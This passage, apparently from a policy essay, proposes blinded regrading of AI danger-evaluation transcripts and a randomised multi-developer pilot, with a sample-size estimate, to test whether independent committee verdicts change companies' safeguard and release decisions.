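The cheapest way for developers to start is to have blinded experts regrade a random sample of test transcripts from past releases, much as Duke re-judged the events in the RECORD trial. This would show within weeks whether blinding changes verdicts, but not whether different verdicts would have changed what the company did.

To find that out, several developers could join a randomised pilot. For each new model and each type of danger, the company's staff would reach a verdict as they do now and send it to an outside statistician. A committee would reach its own verdict from blinded grades. In half the cases, chosen at random, the company's leaders would receive the committee's verdict before deciding on safeguards and release, and in the rest they would receive it only afterwards. The main outcome would be how often the leaders departed from their staff's original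 verdict.

The committee would need the right to break a seal if it saw a serious danger. The statistician would still count such a case in its original half, so that the most alarming cases did not all fall in the same half. The developers would pay into a common fund, and the statistician would publish the results on a fixed date whatever they were.

If leaders departed from the staff's verdict in 5% of sealed cases and 30% of open ones, the pilot would need about 70 independent cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Verdicts on the same model are related, so it would need somewhat more. Gomez and colleagues cite a rate of one major release every 110 days. If four developers each released models at that rate and judged three types of danger per release, they would produce about 40 cases a year, so the pilot would take roughly two years.

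A decision can change without improving, so another team with more time and better tools should test the same model again six months after each verdict, to see whether the staff or the committee was closer to the truth. If the staff and the committee nearly always agreed, developers could reasonably save the money spent on the committee, as sponsors of some well-blinded trials could. If the committee was usually right and the leaders still ignored it, better grading would not be enough, and the committee would need the power to delay a release.
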